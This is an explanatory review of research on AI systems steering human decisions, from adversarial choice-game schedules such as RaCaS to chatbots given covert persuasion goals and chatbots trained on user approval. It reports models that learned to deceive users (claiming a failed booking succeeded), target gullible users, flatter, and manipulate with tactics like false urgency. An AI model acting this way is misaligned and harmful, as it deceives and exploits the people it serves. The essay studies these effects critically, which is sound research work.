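Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a related method to help people play a cooking game better. Their program learned from recordings of ordinary play between pairs of people, without a simulated person to practise on. It can learn ways of influencing people that nobody in the recordings used on purpose. In their illustration, a player in one game puts a plate on the counter, and a player in a different game picks up a nearby plate. By combining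 these events, the program can learn that leaving a plate beside a partner will lead them to serve the soup.

### A competition to steer people

Machine learning may not be necessary for this much influence. When Dan and Loewenstein published their simulations, they announced a competition based on the game with two squares. Entrants had to schedule 25 rewards on each side so that people would choose the target as often as possible. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ schedules that can be set in advance. Someone with a mathematical model of choice can use a computer to search for a good one, an approach Dan and Loewenstein call choice engineering. Without such a model, people have to rely on psychological rules of thumb.

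The competition tested the entries on 3,521 people. Two papers seem to credit different winners. The organisers conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that choice engineering was the most successful method. Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the best schedule used CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration), a model that combines several tendencies in how people choose. Ori Plonsky, who developed CATIE with Ido Erev, worked with the organisers on the study.

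Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that their own entry, RaCaS, beat every other entry. People chose its target 69.8% of the time. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by its designers, describes how colleagues who tried their earlier schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic. The designers guessed that people might enjoy finding a pattern enough to stick with it, and RaCaS grew from that guess.

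RaCaS therefore rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, so the person always has a new pattern to discover. If they try the other side, the pattern pauses until they commit to the target again. RaCaS places most of the other side's rewards in rounds when the person expects one from the target, and puts any left over in the final rounds.

The two claims almost certainly concern different tracks. Under Dan and Loewenstein's rules, static schedules, which are fixed in advance and the same for everyone, competed separately from dynamic ones, which react to each person's choices. RaCaS was a dynamic entry. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe an earlier paper by the organisers (2023) as covering the static track. CATIE therefore appears to have won the static track, while RaCaS won the dynamic track and had the highest score overall.

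RaCaS was a dynamic entry and its ability to react gave it an advantage, so its higher score doesn't show that hunches work better than models. Entries in the same track make a fairer comparison. The RaCaS team also submitted static schedules based on rules of thumb, and the best of these reached about 64%, not significantly different from the winner of that track. Technion UK says that CATIE significantly outperformed schedules based on intuition. Both could be true if CATIE beat such schedules as a group but not the best of them.

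Reacting to the individual added only about 5 percentage points, the margin by which RaCaS beat the best static schedule. That schedule treated everyone alike and still produced roughly three quarters of RaCaS's shift away from 50%. RaCaS also did about as well as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary in essentially the same game, although the two never competed directly. The main advantage of machine learning may be that it doesn't require a hunch about what will sway people, since Dezfouli and colleagues used the same general method in three quite different games.

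People steered by RaCaS earned about 25 cents on average, no more than they would expect from choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 cents, compared with 24.6 cents for the rest. The more adventurous players might have done better anyway, so this doesn't prove that the pattern cost people about three cents. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also can't tell whether people liked the pattern itself, the feeling of control or the lower risk.

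### Could one model work for every task?

Dezfouli and colleagues needed new records of human play for each game, which a general model of human choice might make unnecessary. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model using more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Their model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised models in all but one of the experiments they compared. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It also predicted choices in some kinds of experiment that were not in its training data.

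An adversary practises on a simulated person, so the simulation has to play the whole game as a person would, as well as predict the next choice accurately. Binz and colleagues found human-like behaviour in three tests in which Centaur played without a real person's previous choices to guide it, but *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that its behaviour under that condition differs systematically from people's. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes the output of recent versions as often difficult to distinguish from human data. Even a model that imitates ordinary play convincingly might react differently from a person once an adversary began to manipulate it. The decisive test would be to train an adversary on such a model and then try it on people.

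A model of people learned from data can be more useful to an attacker than one based on psychological theory. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant that tried to mislead 25 teams of people did more damage with a learned model of them than with a theory-based one.

It also seems easier to predict how a group will err than what one member will do. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people make decisions while talking to a chatbot, then asked language models to predict each person's decisions from their demographic details and conversation. The models had mixed success with individuals but reproduced the group's biases, including the way some biases grew stronger after a demanding conversation. GPT-4 models did better than the newer GPT-5, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better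 at predicting people.

### From two squares to a shelf of wine

The game with two squares removes almost everything that normally guides a choice. People had no prior reason to prefer either square, couldn't discuss the game with anyone and had only a cent at stake each time. Someone choosing a bank or a bottle of wine has tastes, memories and other sources of information, any of which might weaken the influence of a well-designed schedule.

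Evidence on another bias suggests how much difference this can make. Suppose a shopper is undecided between a decent £6 wine and a better £9 one. Adding a third wine that is worse than the £9 bottle but costs £10 shouldn't affect the decision, but in many laboratory experiments such a decoy makes people more likely to choose the option that clearly beats it.

Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for the decoy effect in 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain. They found that it changed preferences by only about 1%. It was much weaker among people who bought wine often, perhaps because they relied on experience rather than comparing the bottles on the shelf. The paper also cites laboratory studies that found the effect only when the options were described in numbers, and a field experiment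 on a flight-booking site that found no effect.

In the wine study, Devine and colleagues inferred what was on the shelf from what other customers bought in the same shop that day, so they would have missed a decoy so poor that nobody bought it. Nobody had arranged the wines to steer particular customers, either. The study therefore can't show how well an adaptive system would work in a shop, but it is a good reason not to assume that a 20-point shift in a game would carry over to real purchases. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite similar evidence on nudges in general, from a meta-analysis that, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes, put the average effect at 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. The earlier meta-analysis of defaults alone found a much larger effect than 0.04, so results for one kind of influence may not apply to another.

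The experiments could also understate what a company can do. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues chose many of RaCaS's settings arbitrarily and expect better ones to increase its effect. Dezfouli called his team's research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering", according to CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked. Unlike the experimenters, companies don't have to make both options equally rewarding, and they can observe the same customer for years rather than for 100 choices. A platform with millions of users can test its methods on them directly, so it wouldn't need a simulated person.

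## Do language models change decisions by manipulating people?

The programs that steered people in Dezfouli and colleagues' games could only hand out rewards or choose what to show next. A language model can also argue, flatter and lie. People often change their minds after talking to a model with a hidden goal, but it is much less clear that manipulation is the reason.

### A hidden goal, with and without tactics

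In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people each discussed imaginary decisions with one of three versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. About half chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and the rest chose how to handle a personal problem, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had four options, and the researchers designed one to be the best. For products, the bad options were a suspiciously cheap item that might not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low initial price and a costly subscription. For personal problems, they were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

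The neutral version tried to help. The second version had the hidden goal of talking the person into a particular bad option. Its instructions gave it 100 points for succeeding, 50 for any other bad option and none for the best one. The third version had the same goal and a list of 11 manipulative tactics, such as flattery and false urgency. People rated every option before and after a conversation of at least ten turns, and the researchers treated the highest-rated option as their choice.

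| Version of the model | Products: moved to a bad option | Products: moved towards the best | Personal problems: moved to a bad option | Personal problems: moved towards the best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

How often people moved to a bad option differed by a fairly large amount between the neutral version and the other two. Cohen's h, which measures the distance between two proportions, was between 0.64 and 0.68, and researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. However, these moves included switches from one bad option to another, so the figures overstate how many people abandoned a good choice because of the model.

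The list of tactics made no significant difference. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to sway people, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes the result similarly. But the version without the list was also told to consider the weaknesses that went with the person's personality before choosing a strategy. It was still told to manipulate the person, though not how, and GPT-4o probably already knew how to flatter someone.

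Most people found both manipulative versions helpful. When discussing products, 13% of those who used the second version and 29% of those who used the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. This difference could be due to chance.

The experiment had no group that simply read a one-sided case for the bad option, so it can't show how much of the effect came from manipulation and how much from hearing only one side.

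### Comparing conversations with one-sided cards

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, included such a group in a much larger set of experiments. They recruited 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and gave each a question about public policy, investing or health supplements. About a third read six cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, for at least five exchanges. Its covert goal was always to argue for one side. The researchers also instructed it to use particular manipulative cues with half of these people, and not to invent misinformation or deceive when talking to the other half.

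People rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after. Those who started on the other side counted as persuaded if they crossed the midpoint. Those who already leaned the right way counted if they moved at least half of the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. The researchers then offered everyone two chances to act, one of which cost part of a bonus payment.

In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a stable fund and a risky one. The model or the cards promoted one of the funds. People could then ask to speak to a financial adviser, and could stake a real bonus of about $1 on the strategy they had chosen. These are the results for the three countries together:

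| Outcome | One-sided cards | Model with a covert goal | Model also told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Moved much further towards the promoted fund, having already preferred it | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Asked to speak to an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Staked some of the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |

Both versions of the model did significantly better than the cards on everything except requests for an adviser. The instruction to manipulate made a significant difference only in the second row.

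Some of the model's advantage over the cards may come from conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in political experiments, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversation may have helped people understand the technical details of the funds, which would be a benefit.

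The finance results don't clearly show harm either. Neither fund was the wrong choice. A person who staked $1 would get back $2 if the strategy gained more than 5%, 50 cents if it lost more than 5%, and $1 otherwise. Staking the bonus loses money on average only if a large fall is more than twice as likely as a large rise. The extra 8 to 10 people in every hundred who took the offer may have made a good decision.

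### How often did the model manipulate?

Akbulut and colleagues used a second language model to check the replies in the public policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, disparaging another group, raising doubts about other sources, and raising doubts about the person's own judgement. The second model found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the one that wasn't.

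The grader matched outside academics' labels on 94.8% of clear examples. The researchers also had people label replies that an earlier version of the grader had flagged, many of them borderline, and the grader agreed with those labels only 57.3% of the time. On a small sample of these harder cases, the academics agreed with the grader only slightly more often than chance would predict, and with ordinary people no more often than chance. The borderline cases are unclear to people too, and the 30.3% and 8.8% figures depend on how the grader classifies them. The gap between the two figures is more trustworthy than either one alone, because the same grader produced both.

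The model told to manipulate used cues in more than three times as many replies as the model with only a covert goal, but it didn't influence people significantly more on any of the four public policy measures. About 49% of those who started on the other side switched, compared with 46% for the model with only a covert goal and 31% for the cards. Across all three subjects, the instruction to manipulate made a significant difference in 3 of 12 comparisons, all of them in finance or health. The researchers didn't count cues in those two subjects because they had validated the grader only on public policy.

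Disparaging another group and raising doubts about other sources correlated with more persuasion, while appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less. These correlations may not be causal. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt when a person was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

None of the eight cues covers hiding a goal or leaving out inconvenient facts, and the model did both even when instructed not to deceive. The comparison therefore shows the effect of adding more recognisable cues to a conversation that is already one-sided. To measure the full effect of manipulation, researchers would need another group to talk to a model that disclosed its goal and presented the evidence fairly.

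Giving a model a covert goal seems to lead it to use manipulative cues even without instructions to do so. The researchers also ran conversations between Gemini and simulated people. Gemini's replies contained manipulative cues 1.9% of the time when its task was to help the person decide, 22.3% when it had a covert goal, and 64.5% when it was instructed to manipulate. The last two rates are more than twice those found with real people, so simulated conversations are a poor guide to how often a model will manipulate its users.

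### When the cards did better

In the health experiments, people chose between a stronger supplement with a higher risk of side effects and a gentler one. Among those who already preferred the promoted supplement, 58% became much surer after reading the cards, compared with 50% after talking to the model with a covert goal. The odds of this were 27% lower with the model, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

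The model told to manipulate did better, which accounts for two of the three significant differences. It made 59% of people much surer, and 55% of those who had preferred the other supplement switched, compared with 41% for the model with only a covert goal. This may be evidence that manipulation works, or the instruction may have helped mainly by making the model a better conversationalist. People rated the knowledge of the model without that instruction at only 2.8 out of 5 on health, compared with more than 4 on finance and policy. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to the information supplied. The model told to manipulate scored 3.3 on health.

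The health cards were also more persuasive than the cards on other subjects, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from other users. Neither version of the model made people significantly more willing to give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

Results also differed between countries. In health and public policy, Indians were more willing to act than people in the other two countries, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. A company or regulator that measured only a model's effect on Americans' beliefs could badly misjudge its effect on Indians' actions.

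### Persuaded by facts or by the number of claims?

Manipulative cues add little, but telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence can make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, telling the models to use one of eight strategies. With the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can", a conversation moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Telling it to appeal to the person's moral values made it less persuasive than the plain instruction did.

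Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Making more checkable claims looks like rational persuasion, but misrepresenting the facts is a form of manipulation under the definition used here.

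People may also show a bias by treating a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case. When told to concentrate on facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and the average conversation in the study lasted nine minutes, which is too short to check them all. The experiment can't distinguish this bias from careful weighing of the evidence. A further study could keep the number of claims the same but make them weaker. If people still changed their minds as much, they would be responding mainly to quantity.

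A model can also change decisions without having any goal. In a study described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI-written summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university says the summary readers were 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 62% more likely.

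The researchers had chosen summaries that greatly changed the tone of the review, for example from negative to positive. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that only 26% of summaries changed the tone at all. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), breaks down the changes for four older models and 1,000 electronics reviews. Negative reviews became positive in only about 1% to 2% of summaries. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would probably discourage buyers. A typical summary would therefore have a much smaller effect than the chosen ones, and possibly the opposite effect.

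These buyers weren't necessarily biased either. If a summary turns a complaint into praise, a rational reader who trusts it will be more likely to buy.

### Does it help to know the person?

Tailoring a message to its reader can work only if different things persuade different people, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers disagree about how much people differ in this way. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that tailoring worked. In one experiment, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for people with opposite personalities, such as outgoing and reserved. The 471 participants tended to rate the advertisement that matched their own personality as more effective. The preference was modest for three of the four traits tested and absent for the fourth, agreeableness. Telling participants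 that an AI had tailored the advertisements to different personalities didn't significantly weaken the preference.

This experiment measured people's opinions of phone advertisements, not whether they bought the phone. It also compared a matching advertisement with one written for the opposite personality, so an outgoing person might have preferred the first because it appealed to them or because the second put them off. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) separated these possibilities by adding a generic message in two studies of charity appeals. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than the generic one in both studies, but correctly tailored messages raised more money than the generic one in only one. Some of the apparent benefit of personalisation may therefore come from comparing it with messages that put people off.

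Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalised conversations were on average only 0.43 points more persuasive than ordinary ones. No method of personalising added more than one point. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons, and others also received details such as age and political party. An ordinary chatbot can already respond to whatever a person tells it, so this extra information may add little.

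Other results are mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given demographic information about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters. An earlier study by Hackenburg and Margetts, described in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), found no benefit from tailoring political messages to demographic details. They warn against concluding that personalisation can't work, because they tested only one model and one way of instructing it.

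Learning what persuades people in general was more useful. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. A chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive, and raised the effect of one small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9. It added only about 0.6 points for the most advanced commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

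These experiments tested whether personal information helps a model argue, but a company can exploit someone without making an argument. The company with the free trial can send the same message to everyone it picks, because its profit depends on whom it picks. A gain of less than half a point from personalised political conversations doesn't measure how much money a company can make by predicting whom to target.

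### From a one-dollar bonus to real life

Researchers can't ethically trick people into losing their savings. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), another study of chatbots with hidden incentives, limited the risks of its scenarios and explained the deception to participants afterwards. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary purchases and excluded people with reported physical or mental health conditions. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, supplements and charities, and stopped people from leaving the browser window to look things up.

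Outside a laboratory, people can ask a friend, read other reviews or wait a week. They may already know the product, as the regular wine buyers did. Abeer Alessa, who led the San Diego study, told UC San Diego that the effect could be much more extreme when more is at stake. But it could also be smaller, because people have more reason to check a review before an expensive purchase.

The public policy experiments suggest that changes of opinion only partly carry over into action. Compared with the cards, the model led 14 to 18 more people in every hundred to switch sides and 5 to 7 more to sign a petition. The increase in donations was under three in every hundred and not statistically significant, though few people donated in any group, which limits how large that difference could be. *Sensed but Not Told* describes a similar pattern in conversations about charity, where changes to a chatbot's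 emotional language and personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

These experiments could also understate the danger because the conversations were short and the people in them had no existing relationship with the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained a month after people had talked to GPT-4o.

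Models have also become more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. It also reports that hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. At that scale, a company could profit from an effect too small for most of these experiments to detect.

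## Can a system learn to exploit users without being told to?

Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary to steer people, and the researchers in the persuasion experiments gave chatbots a hidden goal. A company may instead just reward a system for clicks, time spent or approval, which is called engagement optimisation. Suppose a chatbot sometimes praises a user's bad plan and sometimes points out the flaw. If praise earns more thumbs-up ratings, training makes praise more common, even though nobody programmed the chatbot to exploit vanity. Users' reactions to the praise then become new training data. Lerman describes this as a feedback loop, in which small initial differences can grow.

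### When more use means less benefit

A company might reward time spent because it sincerely believes that people spend time on what they value. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, the platform cares only about its users' benefit and can still harm them. The model divides a person into an impulsive side and a considered side. After each video, the impulsive side may start another one at once. Only when it doesn't can the considered side decide whether to leave. The averages for a visit are:

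Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Here v is the value of a video to a person who still wants to watch, and W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere. After each video, q is the chance that the person still wants more, and p is the chance that impulse keeps them watching. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The person then wants five videos on average and gains 10 from them. Each further video lowers their total gain by 1, because they get nothing from it and lose the time.

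| Moreishness (p) | Videos wanted | Videos watched | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 5 | 0 (stops visiting) | 0 |

At 0.91, a visit would leave the person slightly worse off, and the person in this model foresees that and quits. If a platform kept making its videos more moreish, use would climb to about 15 videos a visit and then collapse. At the peak, the person would gain nothing from visiting. Someone who didn't foresee the wasted time would keep visiting even though it left them worse off.

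Better videos can produce the same viewing figures as a high p. If p is zero but the videos are interesting enough that the person wants nine of them, they watch nine and gain 18. In the table, they also watch nine when p is 0.80, but gain only 6. A platform that sees only the number of videos watched can't distinguish the two cases.

Content that tempts people to keep consuming it isn't always bad for them, since it may also be more enjoyable. Heavy use can be a poor measure of what people value even when impulse plays no part. For example, someone may have to watch a long series of instructional videos because the platform didn't offer a short one.

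### What an engagement-ranked feed selects

Testing this on a real platform requires asking people what they want as well as recording what they do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did so with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. The researchers collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked the participants whether they wanted to see tweets like these.

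Milli and colleagues found that the ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. People liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so in politics it seems to have increased use while selecting tweets that people wanted less.

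The researchers also re-ranked each person's tweets by what the person said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but mainly by removing tweets that came from political opponents or attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so what people say they want can be partisan too. The study captured only one moment, so it can't show whether the ranking changed anyone's views.

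Some kinds of engagement may be worse guides to people's wishes than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of each of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter), such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with a correlation of 0.30, while posts the feed promoted tended to go against them, with a correlation of −0.15.

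Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that went against their values. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who often argues in replies might therefore see more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. In a replication, the feed still went against Democrats' values but matched Republicans' values very slightly.

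### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among posts that people have already written, a chatbot can write whatever earns approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of the danger. The researchers started with a small version of Llama 3, a Meta model that had already received safety training. They used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the chatbot to write more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated. Within a few rounds, it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings they tried.

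| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a broken booking tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the dangers |
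| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In these runs, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. Williams and colleagues then made most users in the therapy setting reward good advice instead. Suppose 2 users in 100 reward encouragement to take drugs and the other 98 punish it. A chatbot that treats all users alike can please at most 98 of them, but one that recognises the two gameable users can please all 100 by encouraging only those two.

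The chatbot learned to do this even when only 2% of users were gameable, and it behaved well with the rest. It could recognise the gameable users because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions didn't imply this, so other differences between the users were enough for the chatbot to tell them apart.

The researchers tried two main fixes. Adding safety training examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and more often tried to talk the user out of booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, often showed no change after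 the harmful training.

These experiments show that a chatbot can find a user's weakness through training without being told about it. They can't show how common that weakness is among real people, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. Williams and colleagues concede that their setting involving advice on harmful actions is unrealistic.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar pattern when they trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. The 14% is a relative increase, so deception could still have been rare.

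### Flattery for a few people or for everyone

A chatbot can target gameable users only if it can recognise them. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when it can't. They trained a small language model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong.

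Before this training, the model sided with 34% of the posters whom the forum had judged to be at fault. Training without any validation-seekers left that figure almost unchanged, but it rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of users who were validation-seekers. The model could still distinguish people who were at fault from people who weren't, but it became more likely to side with both.

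Asking for honesty gave people no measurable protection. Among posters at fault, the model's support rose by 11 percentage points for those who asked it to tell them if they were wrong and by 13 for those who didn't. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model mostly reserved its support for people seeking validation. It sided with them almost every time, whether or not they were at fault, and became more critical of the others. Hiding people's weaknesses from a system may therefore spread the harm to everyone instead of removing it.

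The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models resist such training better. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of Williams and colleagues' settings to train 11 models of different sizes. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting but more when giving general advice or discussing politics. When the researchers told the chatbots in the general advice setting to act as therapists, larger size no longer predicted more exploitation.

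Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following an explicit cue to be careful, but also better at noticing subtle signs that someone wants validation. The protection in the therapy setting seems to come from safety training, because two medium-sized models without it became about as exploitative as the smallest chatbots. All 11 models were far smaller than today's leading models, so the results may not apply to those.

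### Approval from real users

Meta has tested this kind of training on the public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot partly on the "Love" reactions that people can add to its messages. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so the researchers built a model to predict which replies would. They then rewarded the chatbot for replies that the model rated likely to get a "Love" reaction, as well as for helpfulness and safety.

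In a live test, the chatbot version with the most weight on Love reactions received 28% more of them than the version with none. It also scored lower on helpfulness and safety. With too much weight on predicted Love reactions, the chatbot began ending messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use the reaction to end a conversation warmly, so the chatbot had probably learned to prompt it without being more useful.

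OpenAI had a more serious problem with an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

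Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

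OpenAI relied on users' approval twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to release the model, and it was misleading both times. The company described how the model behaved, but didn't report how much the new reward contributed compared with the other changes, or any measurement of what the model led people to do.

### Is approval the main cause of flattery?

Two studies challenge the idea that chatbots flatter people mainly because people reward flattery. Developers usually train a model on examples of good answers and then on comparisons, in which people or other models have picked the better of two answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage. Before training on comparisons, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. The comparisons raised the score in only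 four of nine tests, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at the comparisons themselves. On Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on chatbots' answers, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 28% of cases and less agreeable in 20%. Some of this preference was reasonable because the user was right. But when users made mistaken claims about morality or personal relationships, the gap grew from about 9 percentage points to 23. The gap disappeared in another set of comparisons, collected for research on diverse values from people recruited in five countries.

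These findings suggest that much flattery comes from the text and examples that developers choose, but they don't show that adding a reward for approval is harmless. Yang and colleagues studied ordinary training, without a reward from live users. Zhang and colleagues changed only the mix of simulated users and found that flattery rose.

Chatbots can also become more sycophantic without further training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happens generally.

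### Does engagement track what people value?

Companies can reply that people usually watch, click on and praise things for good reasons. Economists often trust choices more than survey answers, which may not predict what people do. Several findings above support this reply. Twitter users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, and people on X tended to like and repost posts that matched their values. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that replies likely to earn Love reactions also tended to score well on helpfulness. New users who loved a 10-point higher share of messages had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week.

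But returning is weak evidence of how much someone benefits. The person in the video example would gain 10 from watching five videos, but they keep visiting even when they watch 14 and gain only 1. Their return shows only that they expect a visit to be better than no visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement serves people almost as well as possible if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Whether a platform meets those conditions has to be measured.

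They suggest asking people how satisfied they are after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop watching. A platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the example, someone who wanted to watch five videos but watched nine would reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the viewing figures.

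Experiments can provide stronger evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies in which people who stopped using social media for the experiment seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. These results cast doubt on the idea that the time people spend on a platform measures how much they benefit from it, but they don't show how much of the problem comes from engagement optimisation.

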